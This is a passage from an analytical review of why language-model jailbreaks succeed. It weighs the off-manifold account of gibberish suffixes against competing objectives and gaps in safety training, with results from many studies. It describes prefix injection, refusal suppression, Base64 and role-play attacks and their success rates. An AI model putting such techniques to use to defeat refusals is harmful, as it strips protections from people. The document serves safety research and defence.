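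Another comparison in the same study addresses part of this problem. Cherepanova and Zou also asked the models in plain English to repeat each target sentence, and measured the sentence's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity after the plain request was about 12 for the harmful strings and 7 for the Wikipedia sentences. After the gibberish prompts, the figures were about 1.6 and 1.8, so the model no longer appeared less likely to repeat harmful text. This is some of the best evidence for the account, although the search for gibberish prompts directly optimized perplexity, and repeating an unpleasant sentence differs from answering a dangerous question.

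The same experiments count against the simplest version of the account, in which improbability alone is enough to make a prompt work. The optimized prompts were about as improbable as random strings of tokens, with an average log perplexity of 11.7, compared with 11.6 for random strings and 4.1 for natural prompts. Yet the models typically responded to a random string by saying that the question made no sense. The optimized prompts also had slightly more internal order than random ones, and some of their tokens seemed related to the target text. Prompts optimized to produce Wikipedia sentences, for example, often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target, but having more of them did not make a prompt significantly more likely to work.

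Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. This fragility could come from a steep, arbitrary slope or from a string in which a few tokens carry most of the information. The study does not distinguish between the two.

Gibberish can also mislead reward models, which score answers during training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes gibberish that a leading reward model rated above GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time.

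### Where gibberish lands inside the model

Examining a model's activations is a more direct way to test whether gibberish puts it in an unusual internal state. Cherepanova and Zou plotted Llama 2's activations at the last token of each prompt and found separate clusters for optimized, natural and random prompts. The plot reduced thousands of dimensions to two, which can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so this evidence is only suggestive.

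Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) provide a firmer test in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, using the "evil twins" method to pair natural prompts with garbled equivalents on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. The garbled prompts relied more on tokens rare in the training data. Simple probes could distinguish garbled prompts from natural ones using a small number of activations, but similar probes did little better than chance at distinguishing one set of natural prompts from another.

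Melamed, McCabe and Huang then checked whether the garbled prompts depended on this distinctive activity. They set the most distinctive activations to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In most layers, this disturbed the natural prompts about as much as the garbled ones. In the instruction-tuned models, each pair of prompts produced similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle layers and similar ones again near the end. The models evidently process garbled text somewhat differently but can still reach an ordinary result. None of these prompts was a jailbreak, so the experiments did not test what happens when a suffix prevents refusal.

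If unusual activations make a jailbreak work, moving them back should restore refusal. *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu's 2026 undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, tested a similar intervention on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Xu searched for a suffix for each of 800 harmful requests and obtained 47 harmful answers. Xu then steered the model towards refusal, using the difference between mean activations over the first eight tokens of refusals and of harmful answers. This blocked 11 of the 14 harmful answers in the test set, and nine of those 11 became refusals. The model still answered all 50 harmless test requests normally.

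The result is encouraging as a defence, though 14 cases are very few and Xu reported the best of several steering strengths on those same cases. It is weaker evidence about off-manifold inputs. Xu calls the regions of activation space a "safety manifold", but they consist of refused and accepted replies, and Xu did not measure how far a prompt lies from natural text. The intervention could work just as well if the suffixes succeeded because they meant something to the model. The harmful answers also did not form a separate region. In the test set, they were on average slightly closer to the refusals (a distance of 2.91) than to one another (2.98).

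### Harmless features that undo refusal

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, challenge the idea that suffixes work because models are poorly aligned on unusual inputs. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they suggest that a suffix can represent a feature the model already uses. They had a model rewrite answers to harmless prompts as either poems or structured points. For each style, they searched for a suffix that would produce it on any prompt. They used no harmful text at this stage.

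On Llama 2 7B, both suffixes worked well as style instructions, producing the intended format on 88.4% of new harmless prompts for poems and 87.0% for structured points. But on harmful requests, the structured-points suffix led to harmful answers 67.8% of the time and the poem suffix 0.0% of the time. On Mistral 7B, which has weaker safeguards, those rates were 88.3% and 66.8%, respectively.

These results favour the features view. Patterns from entirely harmless data were enough to defeat refusal, and two suffixes made by the same method, with similar control over style, had opposite effects on Llama 2. A suffix's effect on the model's behaviour appears to matter more than its origin in a search. But every answer in the training data was helpful, so the suffixes may push the model towards answering in general, as well as towards a style. Comparing them with plain-English requests for the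 same formats would help to show whether the format itself is responsible.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also derived suffixes from harmful examples and added them to harmless prompts. Some suffixes made the model write in the style of a basic programming lesson, and others made it repeat itself. But they had to search for these suffixes, and many others had no effect they could recognise. Some jailbreak suffixes therefore clearly contain features, while the rest may contain features too subtle to see or none at all.

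Duan and colleagues, whose garbled passages models could partly understand, ran a rough textual counterpart of the mislabelled-image experiment. They fine-tuned models on about 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, garbling the instructions but leaving the answers readable. On ordinary instructions, these models won between 47% and 52% of comparisons against models trained on the readable versions. On a broader set of tests, Llama 3 8B scored 0.557 after training on natural instructions, 0.547 after training on garbled ones and 0.516 when the instructions were left blank. The model evidently learned a good deal from the answers alone, so these results are limited evidence that garbled text can teach a model almost as well as natural text.

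The garbled strings were also partly natural. The search started from the shuffled words of the original, and when Duan and colleagues barred those words, performance dropped substantially. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about suffixes with no recognisable words.

### Why unusual text is not enough

Fluent jailbreaks are the most obvious difficulty for the off-manifold account, because role-play and persuasion succeed with prompts that would pass any perplexity test. A long role-play prompt could still be called unusual, since few people write one except to jailbreak a model, but if "unlike natural text" covers every prompt that safety training missed, it no longer has much to do with the geometry of natural data. The account is more defensible if it applies only to gibberish, and fluent attacks are treated as generalization errors of the kind Stutz and others described.

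Most unusual text has little effect, even when it is gibberish. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that a row of 20 exclamation marks had almost no influence on the model's final activations. In Xu's experiment, the model still refused 752 of the 800 requests, even though their suffixes had been optimized to prevent refusal. The account can accommodate these results if only a few off-manifold directions matter. Suppose the toy case had 1,000 unused dimensions, and the score had its slope of 10 along just one direction among them. A step of 0.2 in that direction would still move the score by 2, but an equally long step in a random direction would typically move it by only about $2/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.06. Random noise would then be harmless, and an attacker would have to search for the dangerous direction, which is roughly what the experiments show.

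It is harder to explain why the effect is compliance. If behaviour off the manifold were left to chance, strange inputs should cause many kinds of errors, including nonsense and refusals of harmless requests. Part of the explanation is that GCG searches for agreement. That accounts for the model's first few words, but the model then often continues with a fluent and relevant answer that the search did not specify. Cherepanova and Zou also tried to use gibberish to make models output random strings of tokens, and succeeded less than 3% of the time. After a successful suffix, the model's grammar and knowledge still constrain its output, and only its refusal fails. The geometry of natural data does not explain why refusal is the part that fails.

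## The account that blames conflicts and gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why refusal in particular can fail. In the first, which they call competing objectives, the model's earlier training to continue text or its training to follow instructions outweighs its safety training. In the second, mismatched generalization, the safety examples never covered the kind of input the attacker uses. In both cases, the attack draws out an ability the model already has, whereas a typical adversarial image causes a mistake.

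The theory dates from 2023, shortly before GCG appeared. Its main examples are prompts people wrote by hand, so it is not obvious where optimized suffixes fit.

### Competing objectives

An attacker can write a prompt that makes the goals of a model's training conflict, so that refusing would mean doing something the rest of the training strongly discouraged.

In a prefix injection attack, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal would very rarely follow such an opening, so the model goes on to answer. Refusal suppression depends more on instruction following. The attacker sets rules for the reply that exclude the usual apologies and disclaimers, which makes the first words of a typical refusal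 less likely. Once the model has started to answer, a sudden refusal is again an unlikely continuation.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training rewarded replies that people preferred but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its previous behaviour. Leaving out some terms, this kind of training maximises

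$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the earlier model, KL measures how far their predictions differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A standard result gives the best possible solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reward rescales the earlier model's probabilities but does not replace them. Suppose the earlier model was four times as likely to comply with a harmful request as to refuse it, and the reward multiplies the odds of refusal by 100. The trained model will refuse about 96% of the time. If an attacker finds wording that would have made the earlier model 10,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse, the trained model will refuse only about 1% of the time with the same reward.

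This toy calculation assumes that the reward favours refusal equally for both prompts. Developers could train on prompts like the attacker's and increase the reward for refusing them, so the outcome of the competition depends partly on what safety training covered.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining data are far more varied than safety data, so a model learns many abilities that safety training doesn't cover. If a request depends on one of these abilities, the model may understand it without having learned to refuse it.

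Base64 is the main example of a gap in safety training. Large models probably learn to read it during pretraining, but safety data are unlikely to contain many harmful requests encoded this way. Wei and colleagues could not confirm this because OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the training data for the models in the study. They suggest that similar gaps exist for fluent prompts, such as requests for an unusual output format or several unrelated requests in one message.

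A model can't answer an encoded request that it can't read, so this kind of attack should fail on weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of requests in Base64, the same as with no attack, and 91% of its replies were unclear, often because it did not understand the input. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%. One popular role-play prompt showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. This contrast is good evidence that Base64 attacks exploit an ability that grew faster than the safeguards around it.

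### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks and controls on a curated set of 32 harmful requests. They took half of the requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the rest from Anthropic's tests of its own models. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear. The table shows how often GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models at the time, gave a harmful answer to the simpler attacks and their controls.

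| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Asks for a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request, ordinary reply | 9% | 0% |
| Ordinary request, Base64 reply | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 request with no instructions | 16% | 3% |

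The control results for competing objectives mostly match the theory's predictions. Replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting removed most of its effect on GPT-4, though harmful answers fell only from seven to two out of 32 requests. Claude refused every request in both conditions, so the comparison is uninformative for that model. The evidence for refusal suppression is stronger, because GPT-4 gave eight harmful answers under the original rules and none under the inverted ones. However, the inverted rules encourage apologies, so they are not a neutral control.

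Another attack in the same experiment restricted only the style of the reply, for example by banning long words, and did not mention refusals. It succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4 and 25% with Claude, about as often as the rules that excluded refusals. Wei and colleagues explain that models usually refuse in a professional style, which the restriction makes unlikely. That is plausible, but an odd style could also take the model outside what its safety training covered, which would be mismatched generalization.

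Base64 attacks, the standard example of a gap in the inputs that safety training covers, seem to depend a good deal on the form of the output. When the request was encoded but the reply was in ordinary text, GPT-4 gave three harmful answers, compared with one for plain requests, and Claude gave none. The attack was much more effective when the model also had to reply in Base64. Wei and colleagues infer that the words a model has already written help to determine whether it refuses, much as in prefix injection.

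The strongest attacks combined techniques based on both failure modes. The researchers tested the three best attacks on another 317 harmful requests, which GPT-4 had generated, and didn't read the requests until they had collected the results. The best combination succeeded on 93% of requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. These models are now long out of date, so the figures matter mainly as a test of the theory. The results for Claude also suggest that closing one gap in safety training can leave others open. Claude had apparently been trained to refuse harmful role-play, and three of the four role-play prompts from a popular jailbreak site failed every time, while the fourth succeeded on 9% of requests.

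### Where optimized suffixes fit

GCG optimizes a suffix to make an agreeable opening likely, much as prefix injection does. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists adversarial suffixes among the attacks that exploit a model's tendency to continue text. On this view, suffix attacks are a case of competing objectives.

Prefix injection gets the model to open agreeably by asking it to, and the model has been trained to follow instructions. A gibberish suffix usually contains no instruction that a person can recognise. It also works better than a plain request for agreement, which Zou and colleagues describe as only marginally successful. Competing objectives could explain why the model continues after an agreeable opening, but not how the suffix produced that opening. The readable fragments that Li and colleagues found might supply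 the missing instruction in some suffixes.

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, instead classify GCG as mismatched generalization, as Kumar and colleagues do. This is reasonable, since safety data probably contain few harmful requests followed by gibberish. But safety training does cover the plain request that comes before the suffix, and the model can answer that request without understanding the gibberish, whereas it would have to decode a request written in Base64.

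*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, by Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), puts GCG in a separate class called adversarial robustness. Attacks in this class exploit a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, much as adversarial images do. But the paper attributes this sensitivity to regions of harmful text with too few training examples, which is hard to distinguish from a gap in safety training. The class also includes readable attacks that paraphrase the request, so it does not separate gibberish from fluent text.

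The more useful distinction between the two accounts is whether pretraining covers the input. Mismatched generalization requires an input that pretraining covers but safety training does not, so the model uses what it has learned to respond competently and only fails to refuse. The off-manifold account requires an input that neither covers, so training has done little to determine the response.

| | Covered by safety training | Not covered by safety training |
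|---|---|---|
| **Covered by pretraining** | Plain harmful request: the model understands and refuses | Base64 request: the model understands and may comply |
| **Not covered by pretraining** | Rare, since safety data mostly resemble ordinary text | Truly off-manifold input: the response is largely arbitrary |

Both accounts imply that a suffix lies outside the safety data, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the model processes the suffix. However strange it looks, the suffix belongs in the upper right of the table if its effect comes from patterns the model learned from code, formatting or fragments of instructions, and in the lower right if the model learned nothing relevant to it. A single suffix could also contain tokens of both kinds.

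### Whether the theory can absorb any attack

Competing objectives and gaps in safety training are so broad that together they might explain any jailbreak after the fact. If a prompt asks for something that makes refusal awkward, one can attribute its success to competing objectives, and otherwise to a gap in safety training. One could explain a failed attack just as easily, by saying that the pull to comply may have been too weak or the safety training broad enough to cover the attack.

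Published classifications show some of this flexibility. Wei and colleagues list requests for unusual output formats, such as JSON, under mismatched generalization, but their own JSON attack is a version of style injection, which they attribute to competing objectives. Their main example of competing objectives is prefix injection, while Peláez-González and colleagues classify an opening forced directly into the model's reply as mismatched generalization in the output. The taxonomy by Peláez-González and colleagues is also inconsistent about attacks that use one model to rewrite prompts for another. It places PAIR under competing objectives and TAP, a close relative that explores a branching tree of rewrites, under adversarial robustness.

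The theory led to attacks that worked better than the popular ones of the time, and some of its predictions held when they could have failed. An agreeable opening worked better than a neutral greeting, and GPT-4 was more vulnerable to Base64 than GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results support the theory, but an attack can succeed for a reason other than the one that inspired it, and the controls show that the wording matters without showing what happens inside the model. Wei and colleagues claim only "indirect confirmation", since they could not examine the weights or training data of GPT-4 and Claude.

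A stricter test would measure the supposed cause separately from the attack's success. For mismatched generalization, researchers could count how often a particular kind of input appears in the pretraining and safety training data of a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, and use those counts to predict whether an attack will work. For competing objectives, they could look inside a model for separate tendencies to continue the text and to refuse, and change one at a time.

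### Testing the pull to continue

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tests the claim that starting a model's reply with an agreeable opening works through ordinary text prediction. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, supplying this opening cut refusals of 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Blocking attention from the early part of the reply to the opening raised refusals to 24%. When the experiment instead blocked a similar amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusals were about 1%.

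The most informative comparison used the base version of the same model, which had no safety training. The same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. The opening therefore influences the rest of the reply even in a model never trained to refuse, as expected if the tendency to continue from an opening comes from pretraining. The topic of the opening also mattered: when it introduced a poem instead, the chat model rarely refused but produced none of the harmful instructions that the original opening elicited.

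The evidence that this pull competes with a pull to refuse is weaker. Under a less forceful opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. It was more likely to refuse requests that a probe rated as more harmful, but the probe predicted the outcome only moderately well, scoring between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such competition would explain why a forceful opening overcomes nearly every refusal while a less forceful one overcomes only some.

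Deng and colleagues looked for the two sides of the competition in attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention. They studied an attack on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B in which the models usually refused when a phrase was inside the user's message but often complied when it came just after the message. To find the heads responsible, they copied each head's activity from one version of the prompt to the other and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then switched off the most influential heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if it made them less common.

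Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. Under the attack, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 16% of 520 harmful requests. Making three safety heads five times stronger reduced this to 4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64%. The pattern held on two other sets of requests. Deng and colleagues also built a defence that strengthens the safety heads relative to the continuation heads, and it worked much better than a version using randomly chosen heads.

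These experiments are good evidence that some parts of the model make refusal more likely and others make compliance more likely. They are weaker evidence about continuation, because Deng and colleagues defined continuation heads by their effect on harmful answers, not by whether they help the model continue ordinary text. The replies were also limited to 32 tokens, so the experiments measured how the model starts its answer more than whether it completes it.

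Deng and colleagues also conclude that the safety heads mainly help Llama 2 recognise harm and help Qwen carry out a refusal. When the models were asked to judge whether a request was harmful, switching off these heads reduced Llama 2's detection rate from 89% to 52% but left Qwen's at 97%. "Competing objectives" may therefore describe somewhat different internal failures in different models. The study did not test optimized suffixes or role-play, so its inclusion of suffixes among continuation attacks remains a hypothesis.

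### Testing the gaps in safety training

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested whether safety training that defends against familiar techniques separately also defends against them in combination. They combined three readable elements, including an expert role, in prompts for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with one element alone and 71.4% of the time with all three. They interpret this result as support for mismatched generalization.

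The evidence is rather thin. Shida and colleagues report using 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the rates they compare count successful categories rather than prompts, so the increase is from one category to five. They give a separate result for only one of the three elements, and one pair did as well as the full combination. They also argue that the combined tasks overload the model and leave it less capacity to consider safety. That would be a different cause from missing training examples, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. It also does not rule out competing objectives, since an expert role can make a harmful answer seem like legitimate help.

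If safety training mainly taught models to react to alarming words, it would leave gaps almost everywhere, and an attacker could often succeed just by avoiding those words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested this with four groups of 120 prompts, varying whether a request was harmful and whether it contained any from a fixed list of alarming words. The Qwen model refused every harmful request, with or without those words. It also refused 59% of harmless requests that contained listed words and 8% of those that didn't.

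Because Qwen refused all the harmful requests, the test could have missed a small effect of wording, so the study repeated it on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of those without them and 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Whether a request was harmful again affected refusal much more than its wording did. The harmful groups came from the same dataset, but the harmless groups came from different ones, so the difference between the harmless groups may partly reflect other features of the prompts.

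These results are evidence against the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which refusal is little more than a keyword filter. They do not show that refusal extends to every form a harmful request can take, because all the harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of mostly direct English instructions. A probe trained on that collection gave its harmful requests an average score of 0.97, but gave harmful requests from another dataset only 0.49. The lower score may reflect a limit of the probe, since the model could represent the other requests as harmful in a way the probe had not learned to detect. Still, a model that refuses a request when its vocabulary changes might not refuse it after a larger change of form, such as encoding it, translating it into an unfamiliar language or rephrasing it as a question in the past tense.

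## What each account predicts

Whether gibberish and fluent jailbreaks exploit "the same weakness" depends on what the phrase means. The two attacks might have the same cause in training, such as a conflict between the behaviours that different stages reward. They might influence the reply through the same layers and attention heads. They might leave the model in the same state just before it answers, or one change might stop both.

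Two attacks can share a weakness in one of these four senses but not in another. If a developer leaves both Base64 and Zulu out of the safety data, attacks using either one have the same cause, but the model may decode them in quite different ways. A filter that blocks harmful answers is a remedy for both gibberish and role-play attacks, even if they have nothing else in common.

### Why a shared final state is weak evidence

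The final state is fairly easy to measure, but a match between the two attacks' final states is weak evidence that they exploit the same weakness in the other three senses. Any successful jailbreak must keep the model from refusing, so the model will usually have little activity along the refusal direction when it answers, whatever the attack did earlier.

Some invented numbers show how little a match should change anyone's mind. Suppose two successful attacks would both show a weak refusal signal 95% of the time if they had the same cause, and 90% of the time if they had different causes. Someone who started out undecided would then put the probability of a shared cause at

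$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%.$$

A mismatch is more informative. A model can fail to refuse because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) examines these two steps separately. *HARC* (2026) reports that DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack produce three different patterns along the harmfulness and refusal directions while the model reads the prompt. Attacks that differ this way probably work through at least partly different mechanisms, though they could still share a cause or a remedy.

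### Three hypotheses

Under the off-manifold hypothesis, optimized gibberish suffixes work because they are unlike natural text, while fluent attacks work through conflicts or gaps in safety training. Under the safety-training hypothesis, both kinds of attack work through these conflicts or gaps. Under the bottleneck hypothesis, the two kinds have separate causes but both succeed by disabling the same late step in the model's processing, such as the one that turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

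The off-manifold and bottleneck hypotheses could both be true, since strange text could be one of the separate causes in the bottleneck hypothesis. The table therefore uses a strict version of the off-manifold hypothesis, in which the two kinds of attack have separate routes as well as separate causes.

| Test | Off-manifold (gibberish only) | Safety-training failure (both) | Separate causes, one bottleneck | Does it decide? |
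|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity, same meaning | Gibberish becomes much weaker | Little change | Depends on why gibberish works | Yes |
| Raise perplexity, same meaning | May help the attacker | May help the attacker | May help the attacker | No: all agree |
| Paraphrase the prompt | Gibberish fails, fluent attacks mostly survive | Same | Same | No: all agree |
| Add one kind of attack to safety training | Protects against that kind only | Protects against both if they share a conflict, one if they use separate gaps | Protects against one, unless training strengthens the bottleneck | Partly |
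| Disable an early pathway | Stops one kind | Stops both if they share a conflict | Stops one kind | Partly |
| Protect the late refusal step | Stops one kind at most | Stops both if they share a conflict | Stops both | Yes, combined with the early test |
| Transfer a detector between kinds | Fails | Works if they share a conflict | Works only in late layers | Yes, with controls |
| Enlarge the model | No clear prediction | Conflicts remain, gaps may grow | No clear prediction | No, unless safety training stays fixed |

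The safety-training hypothesis makes few firm predictions because it combines two claims. If gibberish and role-play exploit the same conflict, most of the tests should affect them together. If they exploit separate gaps in the safety data, the tests could affect them separately, much as the other two hypotheses predict.

### What the tests can and cannot separate

Lowering perplexity is the most direct test of the off-manifold hypothesis. The test needs two prompts that differ in probability but not in meaning, which are hard to find when nobody knows what meaning, if any, a suffix has for the model. Researchers could instead match strings by their effects, by finding a garbled string and a readable one that change the model's answers to harmless requests in the same way, and then compare the two on harmful requests.

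Raising perplexity is much less useful for telling the accounts apart. If misspelling a request makes a model more likely to answer it, the misspelling may have moved the request off the manifold, or it may have left the request readable and only moved it beyond the safety data.

Paraphrasing should affect the two kinds of attack differently, but that difference would not show why either attack works. A paraphrase replaces the exact tokens of a suffix, so it would destroy the suffix's effect whether that effect was arbitrary and off-manifold or came from a hidden instruction. It also keeps the meaning that a role-play prompt depends on. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses tests of this kind to check whether a defence's assumptions hold for fluent attacks, which is a sound use of them.

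Disabling a pathway tests the mechanism more directly, but the results need careful interpretation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When researchers switch off an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant. A large effect can also mislead. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once because it also disturbs circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.

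Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an effect should appear and what should stay the same. For jailbreaks, the bottleneck hypothesis predicts that blocking one early pathway will restore refusal under gibberish attacks but not role-play, that blocking another will do the reverse, and that protecting a late step will restore refusal under both. Removing the refusal direction would not distinguish the hypotheses, because they all predict that the model will then also answer plain harmful requests.

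If all the attacks used to train a gibberish detector contain harmful requests, it may learn to detect the harmful topic instead of the gibberish. It could then also catch role-play attacks, because they contain harmful requests too. The controls should therefore include harmless requests with the same gibberish suffixes or role-play scenarios, and harmful requests with neither. Even with these controls, the detector cannot show that the model uses what it detects.

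Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. They expect gaps in safety training to grow if a model gains abilities faster than developers extend the safety data. However, larger models usually differ in their safety training too, so a change in vulnerability could come from either size or safety training. The off-manifold hypothesis predicts little about scale, because it does not specify how the unused directions in a network change with size.

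### A double dissociation

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to infer the structure of the mind from the effects of brain injuries. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the two may depend on different systems, or the impaired ability may just be more fragile. Psychologists therefore looked for a double dissociation, in which a second injury spares the first ability and impairs the other.

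The same reasoning applies to retraining a model. In the invented results below, both attacks succeed 60% of the time before developers add examples of one or the other to the safety training.

| Safety training | Crossed pattern: gibberish | Crossed pattern: role-play | One-way pattern: gibberish | One-way pattern: role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With gibberish examples | 5% | 55% | 5% | 55% |
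| With role-play examples | 50% | 10% | 2% | 10% |

The patterns differ in only one retraining result, but that result changes the conclusion. In the one-way pattern, training on gibberish stops most gibberish attacks, and training on role-play stops both kinds. A single general tendency to refuse could explain this, if training on gibberish strengthens it a little and training on role-play strengthens it more. The one-way pattern therefore shows only that gibberish attacks are easier to stop.

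The crossed pattern rules out this explanation, which assumes that the success rates of gibberish and role-play depend only on the strength of refusal and that neither rises as refusal gets stronger. Gibberish succeeds less often after gibberish training (5%) than after role-play training (50%), so refusal must be stronger after gibberish training. Role-play should then succeed no more often after gibberish training than after role-play training, but the rates are 55% and 10%, respectively. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) proves a general version of this result for measures of visual awareness.

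Each attack's success rate has to be compared between the two retrained models, as well as with the other attack's rate on the same model. Suppose gibberish training left success rates of 20% for gibberish and 50% for role-play, while role-play training left 15% and 5%. Role-play training would have lowered both rates further, so one general strength of refusal could still explain the results, even though each model would be better at resisting the attack it was trained against. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies follows the psychologist Tim Shallice in calling such cases resource artefacts, and argues that the crossed comparison avoids them.

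The proof also assumes that stronger refusal never makes either attack more effective. Kadlec and van Rooij discuss a stricter pattern in *Beyond Existence* that allows stronger refusal to raise one rate and lower the other, as long as each rate always responds in the same direction. It requires one pair of conditions in which both rates move in the same direction and another in which they move in opposite directions. The invented results also have this pattern, because each kind of training lowers both rates from 60%. But the smaller changes, to 55% and 50%, could easily be noise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%.

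### What a double dissociation would leave open

The crossed pattern would show that neither kind of training protects against both attacks. It would be weaker evidence that the attacks have separate causes or routes. Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate systems only as the best available explanation, and that other explanations can sometimes explain the pattern equally well.

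Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* gives the example of one person allergic to prawns and another allergic to peanuts. Each can eat the food the other cannot, yet both foods pass through the same digestive system, and their digestion differs only in a few small chemical steps. Gibberish and role-play attacks could likewise share nearly all of their processing inside the model, including a bottleneck, and still respond to different training.

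Another example, which Davies takes from Shallice, fits the safety-training hypothesis even better. Two people with blind spots in different parts of their visual field form a double dissociation, since each can see where the other cannot, but the two parts need not belong to different systems. Similarly, if safety training covered neither gibberish nor role-play, adding examples of one might protect the model only against that attack. The crossed pattern would then appear even though both attacks worked for the same general reason, a lack of relevant safety data.

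Artificial networks give another reason for caution. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports a strong double dissociation after general damage to a network with no separate modules. The dissociation was between frequent items that broke a rule and rare items that followed it. How often each kind of prompt appeared in training could therefore matter as much as any division inside the model.

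Intervening on a model's internal states can give more specific evidence than retraining, which may change many parts of the model at once. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a double dissociation from such interventions in a language model, where one set of directions controlled the value the model reported and another controlled the value it used in reasoning. A similar result for gibberish and role-play attacks would be good evidence that they work through separate routes in the model, but not that they have separate causes in training.

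### Confounds

Even a clear crossed pattern could come from differences between the experiments. Role-play prompts often run to hundreds of words, while a typical GCG suffix has about 20 tokens. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025) reports that longer jailbreak prompts succeeded more often on every model in the study. Longer prompts also differ in content, so length itself may not be the cause, but a fair comparison should still include harmless filler of the same length.

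A defence can weaken two attacks equally but appear to stop only the one that was weaker to begin with. Suppose gibberish succeeds 20% of the time and role-play 90%, and a defence divides the odds of success by ten for each. Gibberish falls to about 2% and role-play to 47%. Gibberish suffixes also vary widely in strength. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, most worked on more than 2% of the requests tested and the strongest on 20–60%, so a single suffix poorly represents gibberish attacks in general.

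The choice of requests matters because persuasion may work best when a harmful request has a plausible legitimate purpose. Some requests in published collections are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. When they sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B at a high-randomness setting, 83% of the requests had at least one answer the judge counted as a success. An experiment therefore needs to try each unaltered request as many times as the attack. It should also test retrained models on new requests, since Beyer and colleagues warn that models can look more robust than they are when the training and test requests come from the same source.

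Judges can create a false dissociation if they misclassify one style of answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, an attack that uses a science-fiction scenario, on 50 requests and three models. A trained classifier labelled none of the 150 cases as successes, while a language model with a scoring rubric labelled 56. If the classifier were the only judge, a defence that made harmful answers more like fiction could appear to have stopped them.

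The hardest confound to remove is that some attacks adapt to the defence and others don't. GCG can search for a new suffix after each round of retraining, while a role-play prompt copied from the web stays the same. If researchers repeat the search but reuse the old role-play prompts, gibberish will seem harder to stop. The bias runs the other way if they reuse old suffixes but let another model rewrite the role-play. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fixed templates succeeded 12.2% of the time on an undefended gpt-oss-20b, compared with 94% for an attacker trained against that model. A fair test would give both kinds of attack a similar budget for adapting to each retrained model and report the results for fixed prompts separately.

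## What optimized suffixes do inside a model

An optimized suffix is easier to study than a role-play prompt because it is a single block of text added after an unchanged request. Researchers can replace the block with other text of the same length, or cut its connection to later tokens, and see how this affects the model's refusal.

### The refusal signal and the heads behind it

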